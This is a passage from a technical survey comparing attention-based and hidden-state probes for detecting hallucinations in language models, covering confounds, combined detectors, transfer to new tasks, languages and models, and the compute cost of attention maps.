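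The study split the items at random within each class and mentions no step to keep paired answers together, so about 70% of test items would have their partner in the training data. The harm is limited because the partner has the opposite label, so a probe that merely recognized the prompt would mislabel the test answer. Repetition in the synthetic set is a greater concern. The set draws on 78 facts with two answers each, which makes only 156 items, so its 400 items must include repeats or close variants. A perfect score on it may largely reflect memorization of the training items.

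### Entropy in the first layer

Of the four datasets, only HaluEval-QA includes a passage with the evidence in its prompts, and attention entropy did far better there than on the others. The study attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. But the signal came from the first layer in all three models. That layer takes word embeddings as input, so its attention patterns depend only on the tokens in the text and their positions.

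A first-layer head could still detect that the last word of the answer also occurs in the passage, which would be a shallow but real sign that the passage supports the answer. It could also respond to something irrelevant. For instance, if the false answers tend to be full sentences and the true ones just names, the last token would often be a full stop in the false answers and part of a name in the true ones. Adding a full stop to every answer would test this.

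Answer length could matter too, and the study reports no control for it. A head that spreads its weight evenly over $n$ tokens has entropy

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{n} = \ln n$$

so longer texts give higher entropy even if nothing else changes. However, the effect of a longer answer is small when the passage is long. After 100 tokens of passage and question, an answer of 3 tokens gives $\ln 103 = 4.63$ and an answer of 13 tokens gives $\ln 113 = 4.73$. Going from 80 to 120 tokens of passage changes the entropy by 0.41, four times as much. Length alone would therefore produce an AUROC of 0.94 only if the passages were very similar in length or the answers very different.

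The study describes attention entropy as complementary to the probe but never combines the two. Combining them could hardly improve results on HaluEval-QA, where the probe alone already scores 0.997 or more. TruthfulQA leaves more room for improvement, but attention entropy performs close to chance there.

### When both signals get training

Yao and colleagues trained probes on each signal using the same labelled answers. The errors are misreadings of the image, such as 60 mph for 50 mph, so they resemble contextual hallucinations more than false answers to closed-book questions. For their best hidden-state detector, they trained a probe on every layer, kept the five that did best on validation data and took a majority vote. Their best attention detector is the network that takes each head's average attention to the image as input.

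Hidden states did better in six of the seven combinations of model and dataset that have both results. The average share of correct decisions was 75.1% for hidden states and 72.8% for attention. For Gemma3-12B, hidden states lead by 0.753 to 0.737 on the three datasets that both detectors covered. Yao and colleagues report a higher overall average for attention, 0.737 compared with 0.727, because only the hidden-state average includes a difficult video dataset. The gap between the signals is much smaller than in the quantized-model study. Yao and colleagues attribute the advantage of hidden states to their richer content. They did not test a combined probe.

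Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about*, trained a separate detector on each of ten internal features. Their accuracies for Llama-2-7B include:

| Feature | HaluEval | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last layer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Attention to key tokens | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Attention entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Lookback ratios match the hidden state on HaluEval and beat it on summaries, where the model has a long article to look back at. But the hidden state comes from the last layer, which is usually not the best one, and a better layer might erase the 0.09 lead. The definition of the ratio is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues print it as a token's attention to previous tokens divided by its attention to all tokens. In a model whose tokens can't attend to later ones, this is one minus the token's attention to itself,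 whereas Chuang and colleagues compare attention to the prompt with attention to the generated text.

Wang and colleagues' results for a second model, Vicuna-7B, contain errors. Overall accuracy must lie between the accuracy on hallucinated outputs and the accuracy on factual ones, but for lookback ratios on HaluEval, they report 0.83 and 0.84 for the two groups and 0.82 overall. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy.

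### Errors in tool calls

The most careful head-to-head comparison involves AI agents that call external tools. To transfer money, for example, an agent writes a function name, an account number and an amount. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model*, by researchers at Devoteam, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, counts a call as hallucinated if it doesn't match a reference call. The prompt contains the request and the available functions, so these errors are also closer to contextual hallucinations than to failures of memory.

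The researchers used 750 to 1,000 calls for each of seven models. They kept calls with the same reference answer in the same part of the data, and used the same training, validation and test calls for both signals. The hidden-state probe joins three vectors from each of eight layers: the state at the function name, the average state over the arguments and the state at the closing symbol. It feeds the result to a small neural network. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this input has 3 × 8 × 4,096 = 98,304 numbers.

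On the attention side, the researchers average the heads of each layer, make the map symmetric and compute five measures of the resulting graph. One is the Fiedler value, the measure of connectivity. A model with 32 layers therefore has only 160 attention features. The per-layer detector gives all of them to a set of decision trees, or to logistic regression for Qwen. Another detector summarizes how each measure changes from layer to layer. The combined detector takes a weighted average of the two signals' scores,

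$$s = \alpha\, s_{\text{attention}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{hidden}}$$

with the value of $\alpha$ that does best on validation data. These are the test AUROCs:

| Model | Hidden states | Attention, per layer | Attention, summarized | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.967 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.947 |
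| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.868 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 | 0.913 |

Attention does well for so few features. The researchers conclude that the best detector depends on the size of the model, with hidden states scoring higher in the smallest models and attention scoring higher at 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The evidence for this is weak because each test set has only about 110 to 150 calls, and the 95% confidence intervals of the hidden-state and attention scores overlap for every model except Phi-4 Mini, where the summarized attention detector failed completely. Even at 14 billion parameters, the intervals are 0.824 to 0.933 for hidden states and 0.873 to 0.959 for per-layer attention.

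A second experiment with only Llama models shows that the ranking is unstable. It used about 437 calls per model and limited both signals to eight layers. Per-layer attention fell from 0.918 to 0.570 for the 1B model and from 0.957 to 0.665 for the 3B model, while hidden states scored 0.886 and 0.919, respectively. For the 8B model, hidden states now led by 0.916 to 0.839. The researchers attribute the low attention scores to the missing layers, although the smaller sample probably also contributed. The hidden-state probe used eight layers in both experiments, yet its score for the 8B model rose from 0.848 to 0.916. That increase of 0.068 is larger than attention's lead of 0.040 in the first experiment.

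The failure on Phi-4 Mini also lacks a good explanation. The researchers attribute it to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and say the shared keys lead to identical rows in the attention map. But each head still has its own queries, so the scores $q_i \cdot k_j$ differ between heads. The three Llama models also use grouped-query attention, and the same detector scored between 0.856 and 0.896 on them.

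### Does combining the signals help?

The tool-call researchers conclude that combining the signals never helps. They compare the combined detector with whichever single detector did best on each model's test set. By that standard, the combined detector scores 0.004 higher for one model, the same for two and lower for four.

This standard is demanding because nobody knows in advance which detector will score higher on the test set. Using one method for all seven models gives an average score of 0.926 with hidden states, 0.920 with per-layer attention and 0.933 with the combination. Compared with hidden states alone, adding attention raises the score by 0.020 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.031 for Phi-4, and changes it by at most 0.005 for the other five models. For the two models where it helps, however, attention alone scores higher than the combination, so the hidden-state score contributed nothing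 there. All these differences are well within the sampling error.

On a harder benchmark with several tool calls at once, the combined detector reached 0.838 for Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with 0.800 for hidden states and 0.742 for attention. This is the study's largest gain over both signals, so it is too strong to say that combining them never helps, although the confidence interval runs from 0.693 to 0.952.

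A weighted average of two scores can also miss useful combinations, such as using attention only for the answers on which the hidden-state probe is unreliable. The researchers therefore also trained a logistic regression and a neural network on all the features together, and again found no reliable gain. But they trained these on the validation data, which is 15% of the calls, with about 100,000 hidden-state features and about 100 attention features. With so few examples, the models could easily miss useful attention features among the others. The researchers report that the learned weights collapsed onto the hidden states.

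However, between 14% and 31% of the hallucinated test calls were caught only by the attention detector, and at most 7% only by the hidden-state probe. The researchers still think the two signals detect overlapping errors, because the attention detector's extra catches mostly occur where the hidden-state scores are noisy. The attention detector may also have caught more because it flagged more calls overall. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would settle this.

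### Attention as a check on the hidden-state update

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two signals in a single feature before any classification. It measures whether a layer moves a token's hidden state towards those of the tokens it attends to. If so, attention probably drove the change; otherwise, the feed-forward network, which many researchers regard as a store of learned facts, may have had more influence.

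Let $\Delta x_i$ be the change that a layer makes to the hidden state of token $i$, and let $x_j$ now stand for the state of token $j$ after the layer. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every token $j$, compute $p_{ij} = \Delta x_i \cdot x_j / \lVert x_i \rVert$, which is large if the change points in the direction of that token's state. A softmax over $j$ turns these numbers into a distribution $P_i$.
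2. Average the heads' attention scores and apply a softmax, which gives one attention distribution $A_i$ for the layer.
3. Take the 20 tokens with the most attention and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $P_i$ and $A_i$.

The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. Averaging it over the tokens of an answer gives one number per layer, and a small neural network uses these numbers to classify the answer.

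To see what attention contributes, Zhang and colleagues replaced $A_i$ with a uniform distribution. Suppose two answers have the same $P_i$ of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but their attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one case and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the other. The original feature is 0 for one answer and 0.37 bits for the other. With uniform weights, both answers get the same value. These are the AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B, with SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's neural network on a raw hidden state, for comparison:

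| Input | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden state (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.775 |
| Hidden-state change, uniform weights | 0.799 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.772 |
| Hidden-state change and attention | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |

Real attention raises the score by 0.042 on average. Each dataset has 10,000 items, a fifth of them used for testing, so the standard error of each score is about 0.01 and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain. The smallest gain, 0.028, is on TriviaQA, where the model had no source text. These gains are the best evidence in these studies that attention weights can improve a feature computed from hidden states.

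The uniform-weights test doesn't show that attention adds to a good hidden-state probe. The version with uniform weights reduces each layer to a single number, and attention may only restore information lost in that step. Raw hidden states work better on some tasks. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA, which uses them, beat the full ICR Probe by 0.823 to 0.768 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.765 to 0.733 for Llama-3-8B. Even SAPLMA isn't a very strong baseline, since a well-regularized logistic regression beat it in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attention without hidden states or add their feature to a raw hidden-state probe. They ran the uniform-weights test only on Gemma-2, where ICR Probe had its clearest lead over SAPLMA.

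Wang and colleagues also combined all their features, which raised accuracy on Llama-2-7B to 0.87 on HaluEval and 0.85 on news summaries, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for the best single feature. Attention may not be responsible for the large gain on HaluEval, because the combined detector also uses the model's token probabilities. The result also depends on how the detector groups tokens. The scores of 0.87 and 0.85 come from windows of four tokens, while windows of eight give 0.82 and 0.83, and averaging over the whole response gives about 0.5. Wang and colleagues don't state which grouping they used for the single features, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining them.

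### Detectors that use the output of attention

Other studies report that adding "attention" features improves hidden-state probes, but they use the vectors that attention outputs, not the attention weights. Any gain could therefore come from the tokens' content instead of the weights.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes three vectors from every layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network and the hidden state. It multiplies each vector by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final hidden state into word probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. It then reduces each vector to one number, the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is lower when the vector favours particular words more strongly.

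Yang and colleagues tested these numbers on three models and four datasets. The entropies of the hidden states alone had an average AUROC of 0.868. Adding those of the attention outputs raised it to 0.897, and adding those of the feed-forward outputs instead raised it to 0.893. Both additions improved the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the benefit seems to come mostly from measuring parts of the layer separately, before they merge into the residual stream. Repeating the hidden-state entropies to match the number of inputs made almost no difference to a linear probe, so the added entropies do contain new information. As with ICR Probe, though, the baseline uses one number per layer, not the full hidden state.

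The full version with all three vectors beat ICR Probe in every case, by an average of 0.121. It doesn't use attention weights, so whatever ICR Probe gains from them is small compared with what a different summary of the layer can provide.

*EnsemHalDet* comes closer to a strong baseline. It trains a logistic regression on the output of every attention head and another on the hidden state of every layer in three vision-language models. It then uses validation data to select up to ten of these detectors and combines their predictions. GPT-4o-mini labelled the models' answers to questions about images by comparing them with reference answers. Over three models and two datasets, the average AUROC was highest for hidden states alone, at 0.832, compared with 0.824 for both signals combined and 0.819 for head outputs alone. Adding head outputs to hidden states raised the score by at most 0.010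 and lowered it by as much as 0.024.

The selection step may have hurt the mixture. For Pixtral-12B on one of the datasets, using both inputs together gives the same scores as using head outputs alone, under all four ways of combining detectors. The selection step most likely chose no hidden-state detectors in that case, even though they did better on the test set.

A preprocessing step mattered far more than the extra input. *EnsemHalDet* uses principal component analysis to compress each hidden state to the size of a head output. On the larger dataset, CRAG-MM, these are the AUROCs with and without that step:

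| Model | Head outputs | Hidden states, uncompressed | Hidden states, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.860 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.871 | 0.782 | 0.864 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.817 |

Without compression, head outputs appear clearly better than hidden states for all three models. With compression, hidden states lead for two models and nearly tie for the third. The hidden states contain the same information in both columns, but about 3,100 training examples are too few to fit thousands of weights well. Any study that finds an advantage for a short list of attention features over raw hidden states could have the same problem. The tool-call study's joint classifiers are especially vulnerable because they use 100,000 uncompressed inputs.

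### Learning from both signals token by token

Most of these detectors summarize attention and hidden states separately, then combine the summaries. The summaries don't preserve which token each attention weight belongs to, so if a head puts 0.6 of its attention on one token, the classifier can't pair that weight with the token's hidden state.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a detector called CHARM that keeps the connection. It represents a text as a graph with tokens as nodes and attention as edges, and the graph can also carry features such as the model's activations. A graph neural network then updates each token's features using those of its neighbours. In a simple version of such an update, with $h_j$ for the features of token $j$, the token receives

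$$m_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad h_i' = \phi(h_i, m_i)$$

where the network learns the functions $f$ and $\phi$ from labelled answers. After several updates, a final part of the network scores individual tokens or the whole response.

This form includes some simpler detectors as special cases. If $f$ returns 1 for prompt tokens and 0 for generated ones, then $m_i$ is the total attention to the prompt, and $\phi$ can compute a lookback ratio from it. If $f$ instead returns a learned property of the hidden state, the network can detect whether the model attended to a token with that property.

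Such a detector can use combinations that a weighted average of two scores can't. Even if it scored well, the attention weights might not be necessary, because a graph network could learn a lot from the activations alone. One could isolate the weights' contribution by training the same network with uniform edges and with edges from another text of the same length, while leaving the activations unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did this for a much simpler detector with their uniform-weight test.

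### The results side by side

The scores below are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. They can be compared only within a row, because the tasks, models and labels differ between rows. *EnsemHalDet* and *TriLens* use attention outputs, and the other studies use attention weights.

| Study | Task | Hidden states alone | Attention alone | Both | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* | Supplied answers, TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 | Not tested | Attention is one untrained number |
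| Same study | Supplied answers with a passage, HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 | Not tested | No control for answer length or format |
| Yao and colleagues | Reading text in images (share of correct decisions) | 0.751 | 0.728 | Not tested | Different kinds of probe for the two signals |
| *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model* | Tool calls, mean of seven models | 0.926 | 0.920 | 0.933 | Small test sets and a weak test of the combination |
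| Zhang and colleagues | Four question sets, Gemma-2-9B | 0.783 | Not tested | 0.825 | One hidden-state number per layer |
| Wang and colleagues | HaluEval, Llama-2-7B (accuracy) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | Last layer only, and "both" includes token probabilities |
| *EnsemHalDet* | Questions about images, mean of six cases | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.824 | Head outputs, not weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Four question sets, mean of 12 cases | 0.868 | Not tested | 0.897 | Attention outputs, not weights, and one number per layer |

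## Transfer to new tasks and models, and the cost of each signal

Most of the scores so far come from detectors tested on the same model they were trained on, with similar data. In practice, a detector will be applied to other kinds of questions and eventually to another model. Van Dijk argues that hidden-state probes tend to learn correlations specific to one task, and proposes a small set of attention features instead. This is plausible because attention weights contain no word meanings, and a classifier with few inputs has fewer ways to learn something irrelevant. But some attention-based probes have many inputs. LapEigvals can use 25 times as many numbers as one hidden state contains.

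Applying a probe to a new dataset or task changes the text the model processes, while applying it to a new model changes what the probe's inputs mean. The evidence on transfer to new datasets and tasks is mixed. Lee and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for different datasets, which suggests that hidden-state probes will transfer poorly. When the task changed, hidden-state probes often lost more accuracy than lookback ratios did, but the performance of lookback ratios also fell to near chance in one of Matys and colleagues' tests.

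### Detecting the task instead of the error

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, looked for a shortcut that detectors could use in RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked contextual hallucinations. Its three tasks are answering questions from retrieved passages, summarizing news, and describing a business from a structured record. In Llama-2-7B's test responses, 82% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

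A rule that flags every business description and nothing else therefore looks like a fairly good detector. With equal numbers of responses per task, it flags 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the others. For a yes/no rule, where ties count half, this gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.54 - 0.12}{2} = 0.71$$

On the same data, SAPLMA had a published score of 0.704, and ReDeEP, which combines attention to the source with a measure of how much the feed-forward networks change the output, had 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version. The advantage over a rule that ignores the answer is thus very small. These are the AUROCs when Dubanowska and colleagues tested each task separately:

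| Detector | Answers | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Every detector, including ReDeEP, performs better on the mixture than on any single task, so the scores it assigns must differ between tasks. For ReDeEP, it is unclear whether the difference comes from its attention score or its other component. Removing word meanings doesn't necessarily remove information about the task, since a model may attend to a structured record differently from a news article.

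The detectors did little better than chance on a new dataset. After training on RAGTruth, logistic regression scored 0.514 on Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD questions, SAPLMA 0.552 and ReDeEP 0.516. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686, so the hidden states contained a signal that the RAGTruth probe missed. ReDeEP still scored 0.516 with settings tuned on SQuAD, so the change of dataset doesn't explain its low score. Within RAGTruth, logistic regression trained on one task and tested on another scored between 0.446 and 0.560.

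ReDeEP also scored lower when tuned on a different dataset, even though it has only a handful of settings. On Dolly, its score for Llama-3-8B was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

The study may understate how well the probes transfer. The researchers chose each probe's layer by its score on all of RAGTruth, which favors layers that identify the task. The labels also differ, because RAGTruth's annotators marked anything the source didn't support, while a language model labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with a reference. ReDeEP was the only detector with an attention component, so the study can't show whether a probe that uses only attention patterns would transfer better.

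Other hidden-state detectors have transferred well. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 for probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval's questions. Those questions may be unusually easy, because in the quantized-model study a single attention measure from the first layer scored up to 0.941 on them without any training. The detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measures how hidden states change under a perturbation. It scored between 0.71 and 0.85 on three models when trained on TriviaQA and applied without retraining to DROP, another question-answering benchmark.

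### New languages and datasets

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compared attention and hidden states on closed-book questions, using six models that work in English and Arabic. It tested detectors on TruthfulQA, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, an Arabic dataset that also covers Arab culture, religion and mathematics. GPT-4o labelled an answer as hallucinated if it contained a clear factual error, which fits the broad sense of confabulation. Its labels agreed with a human annotator's on 91% of a balanced sample.

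The hidden-state features are not raw vectors. They measure how similar the hidden states are between successive even-numbered layers, using two measures of similarity. The attention features apply the same measures to the attention patterns of the odd-numbered layers. A model with $L$ layers therefore has $L - 2$ features of each kind, or 30 for 32 layers. Since the two groups are equally small, a difference in transfer can't come from their number. Averaging the AUROCs over the six models and all directions of transfer gives:

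| Test data | Hidden states | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset and language | 0.684 | 0.620 | 0.681 |
| New dataset, same language | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.652 |
| Same questions, new language | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.593 |
| New dataset and language | 0.560 | 0.581 | 0.598 |

On a new dataset in the same language, hidden-state features outperform attention features by about as much as they do without transfer. This is evidence against the idea that attention features generalize better because of what they leave out. Attention features do better only when the language changes, and most of that advantage comes from one model, the Arabic-focused Silma. On Silma, hidden-state features scored 0.324 from English to Arabic and 0.426 from Arabic to English, so they tended to rank answers in the wrong order. Attention features scored 0.707 and 0.638. Without Silma, the average scores on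 a new language are 0.592 for hidden states and 0.599 for attention.

Adding attention to hidden states makes almost no difference within a language and raises the score by about 0.04 across languages, but attention alone is better than the combination when only the language changes. The HalluScore results are very noisy. The reported F1 scores imply that only about nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers were correct, so one or two of those nine can change its AUROC a lot.

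### Why a probe does not fit another model

A hidden-state probe depends on the coordinates that one model happened to learn. To see this, let $R$ be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Replace every hidden state $x$ in a model by $Rx$, and adjust all the matrices that use hidden states to match. The query matrix, for example, becomes $W_Q R^\top$. Then

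$$(W_Q R^\top)(R x) = W_Q x$$

so the queries stay the same. The same goes for the keys, the values, the attention weights and the generated text, leaving aside details of the rescaling steps. But a probe with weights $w$ now computes $w \cdot Rx$ instead of $w \cdot x$. A quarter turn takes the state (1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the score of a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ from 1 to 0.

There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates for their hidden states, which may not even have the same length. In *CHORD*, classifiers trained on one model's raw hidden states scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on another model's.

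Attention weights have the same meaning in every model, but heads don't correspond from one model to another. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so their order doesn't affect the result, and the 13th head of one model may do the job of the 20th in another. Bar-Shalom and colleagues illustrate this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models wrongly wrote that a restaurant kept the same hours from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the correlation between their lookback ratios at the same layer and head positions was 0.04. Across 104 errors that the two models shared, the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

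### A detector that ignores the order of heads

LEMON, the detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues built, produces the same score however the heads within a layer are ordered. A simplified form of it is

$$\hat{y} = g\left(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(a^{\ell,h})\right)$$

where $a^{\ell,h}$ is the attention of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $f$ and $g$ are learned functions. LEMON applies the same $f$ to every head, so swapping two heads only changes the order of the sum. Averaging after $f$ preserves more than averaging the weights directly. Two heads with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two with weights of 0.5, but if $f$ squares each weight, the averages are 0.41 and 0.25.

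The order of heads doesn't affect the model's computation, so LEMON can ignore it without losing relevant information. Layers run in sequence, but LEMON also ignores their absolute positions, which lets it handle models of different depths. The researchers describe this as a modelling assumption, not an exact symmetry.

In LEMON, $f$ is a graph neural network that also uses token probabilities. To keep the graph small, LEMON puts response tokens into groups of eight, merges the prompt into one node and drops attention weights below 0.1. The training data are RAGTruth's three tasks, with responses from six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Human annotators labelled the responses from three of the models, and Qwen2.5-32B labelled the rest. A check of 90 responses suggested that Qwen's main error was flagging statements as unsupported when the source supported them.

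For each test, the researchers trained on five models and used the sixth only for testing. The average AUROCs over the six models and three tasks were:

| Detector | AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| Average token probability, no training | 0.598 |
| Trained network on token probabilities only | 0.645 |
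| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback ratios fail on new models as badly as hidden states do, so the fact that attention weights mean the same thing across models is of little use until the detector can handle different head orders. LEMON scores 0.096 higher than untrained token probabilities, but attention adds only 0.049 of that, because a trained network that uses only the probabilities scores 0.645. The gain from attention is still useful, and it holds for models the detector has never seen.

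The hidden-state baseline has almost no chance of working on unseen models because it does nothing to align the models' coordinates. It takes layer 24 of every model, fills shorter vectors with zeros and compresses the result to 128 numbers. A fairer baseline would use properties of hidden states that rotation doesn't change, such as the distance between two tokens' states, since $\lVert Rx - Ry \rVert = \lVert x - y \rVert$ for any rotation $R$. In *CHORD*, features that weight tokens by these distances scored 0.62 to 0.67 on unseen models. That is only about as good as perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities, needs no training and scored about 0.63. The result still shows that signals other than attention can transfer between models.

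RAGTruth supplies a source text for every response, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested the trained LEMON detectors on two open-domain question sets without source texts. The ten sets of answers came from models outside the training pool. LEMON averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities used without training. Its scores ranged from 0.551 for Phi-4-mini to 0.794 for SmolLM2-1.7B, with 53 to 100 test responses per set. Surprisingly, features learned from contextual hallucinations carry over to some errors in recalling facts. It is unclear how much of this transfer comes from attention, because these tests don't include the network trained on probabilities.

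### One model that reads every answer

Developers can avoid the coordinate problem by running every model's answers through one fixed model, so that the probe always gets hidden states from the same model. This requires an extra pass through the fixed model, but it also works for closed models, whose internal computations outsiders can't access.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested transfer between models on TriviaQA, using models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Probes worked on answers from other models, including those from the other family. The size of the model reading the answer seemed to matter more than whether it had written the answer, and small reading models generally did worse on answers from stronger models.

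A probe can rank responses well but classify them poorly at its default threshold. The probe in *Grounding Probes* had an AUROC of 0.894 over all of RAGTruth's test responses, but its F1 at the default threshold fell to about 0.40 on responses from two models that hallucinated in about 10% of cases.

### Storing an attention map

Suppose a model has 32 layers with 32 heads each and processes 4,000 tokens. Token $i$ has $i$ attention weights per head, so the full maps contain

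$$32 \times 32 \times \frac{4{,}000 \times 4{,}001}{2} \approx 8.2 \text{ billion}$$

weights, or about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, one token's state from every layer takes only 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 62,500 times fewer. Even the hidden states of all 4,000 tokens come to 524 million numbers, one sixteenth of the attention maps. At 8,000 tokens that share falls to about one thirty-second, because the maps grow with the square of the length.

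Modern software usually doesn't store attention maps. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, processes the scores in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the head's output and discards the weights. A detector that needs the maps has to run the model with a slower method. On Llama-2-13B, LEMON added 6% to 8% to the generation time of one response. Its faster version added 2.6 milliseconds per step, of which LEMON's own network took 0.3 milliseconds, while extracting attention and updating the graph took most of the rest.

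Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, avoid storing the maps by computing the summaries that detectors need during or just after the attention calculation. Consider the share of attention on a prompt of $P$ tokens:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \le P} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

FlashAttention already computes the softmax denominator as a running sum, so measuring the prompt's share of attention only takes a second running sum over the prompt tokens, without storing the individual weights. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the first two belong to the prompt, the exponentials of the scores add up to 10.11 for the prompt and 11.11 for all three tokens, so the prompt's share is 0.91.

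Not every summary is this cheap:

| Summary of the attention map | Detector that uses it | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt | Lookback Lens | A running sum |
| Self-attention, attention to the preceding token | LLM-Check, RAUQ | One recalculated score per token |
| Total attention that each token receives | SinkProbe | A second pass over all scores |
| Shortest connections to the prompt | TOHA | The stored map |

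Van Dijk's divergence should take as little compute as attention to the prompt, because it depends only on a row's entropy and length, and running sums also give the entropy. LapEigvals needs a second pass because its eigenvalues are sink scores minus self-attention. Each sink score combines the weights in a column of the attention map, which come from many rows, and the program has each row's denominator only after finishing that row.

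In the example with 4,000 tokens, one summary per head and token reduces the 8.2 billion weights to 4.1 million numbers. Averaging over the response leaves 1,024, fewer than in a single hidden state. Volodichev and colleagues computed the summaries behind five published detectors for every head of Qwen3-8B, which made a forward pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. On their most demanding example, with 785 response tokens in a text of 7,200, their method needed 23 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 2.1 gigabytes for the standard method. With suitable software, time and memory are therefore no longer strong arguments against most attention-pattern probes, although hidden states remain simpler to use because every forward pass already produces them.

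Some newer models give attention-based probes fewer attention maps to use. In Qwen3.5-9B, only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 have hidden states but no full attention maps, so the detector in *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) could use only 128 heads. Its AUROC was still within about 1.5 points of a competing detector with many more features.

Volodichev and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation improves detection. Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters read other models' answers, and a probe predicted whether the supplied text supported them. Attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 combinations of benchmark and reading model, and never significantly lowered it. Adding seven attention features to 64 hidden-state features raised F1 from 0.557 to 0.637 for the smallest model on RAGTruth's questions, but changed it by at most 0.005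 for any model on HaluBench. This comparison is close to conditional probing, although 64 features are a small part of a full hidden state, and attention features might not have improved a larger hidden-state probe.

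## Whether the probes detect falsehood or something that goes with it

A probe that detected falsehood itself should work on any topic and in any dataset. Most of the probes above lose much of their accuracy when either changes, so they probably rely in part on other properties that wrong answers tend to share. Such a probe can still be useful, but it will miss errors that lack the property. These are the likeliest candidates:

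| What the probe may detect instead | Control that would expose it | Probes at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length and style of the answer | Compare answers of similar length, and train a classifier on the text alone | Both. Length affects attention weights directly, and hidden states also represent wording |
| Topic or task | Test each topic separately | Both |
| Difficulty of the question | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | Both, especially probes that use only the prompt |
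| The model's uncertainty | Compare answers that the model gives with equal confidence | Both |
| Use of stored knowledge | Compare right answers with errors that use the same knowledge | Both, especially probes on attention to the subject |

### Length, style, topic and difficulty

A probe could score well partly by detecting response length, which by itself predicts hallucination on RAGTruth with an AUROC of 0.664. When *Grounding Probes* compared only responses of similar length, its hidden-state probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's performance. The task matters more, since the probe's AUROC averages 0.859 when computed separately for each task.

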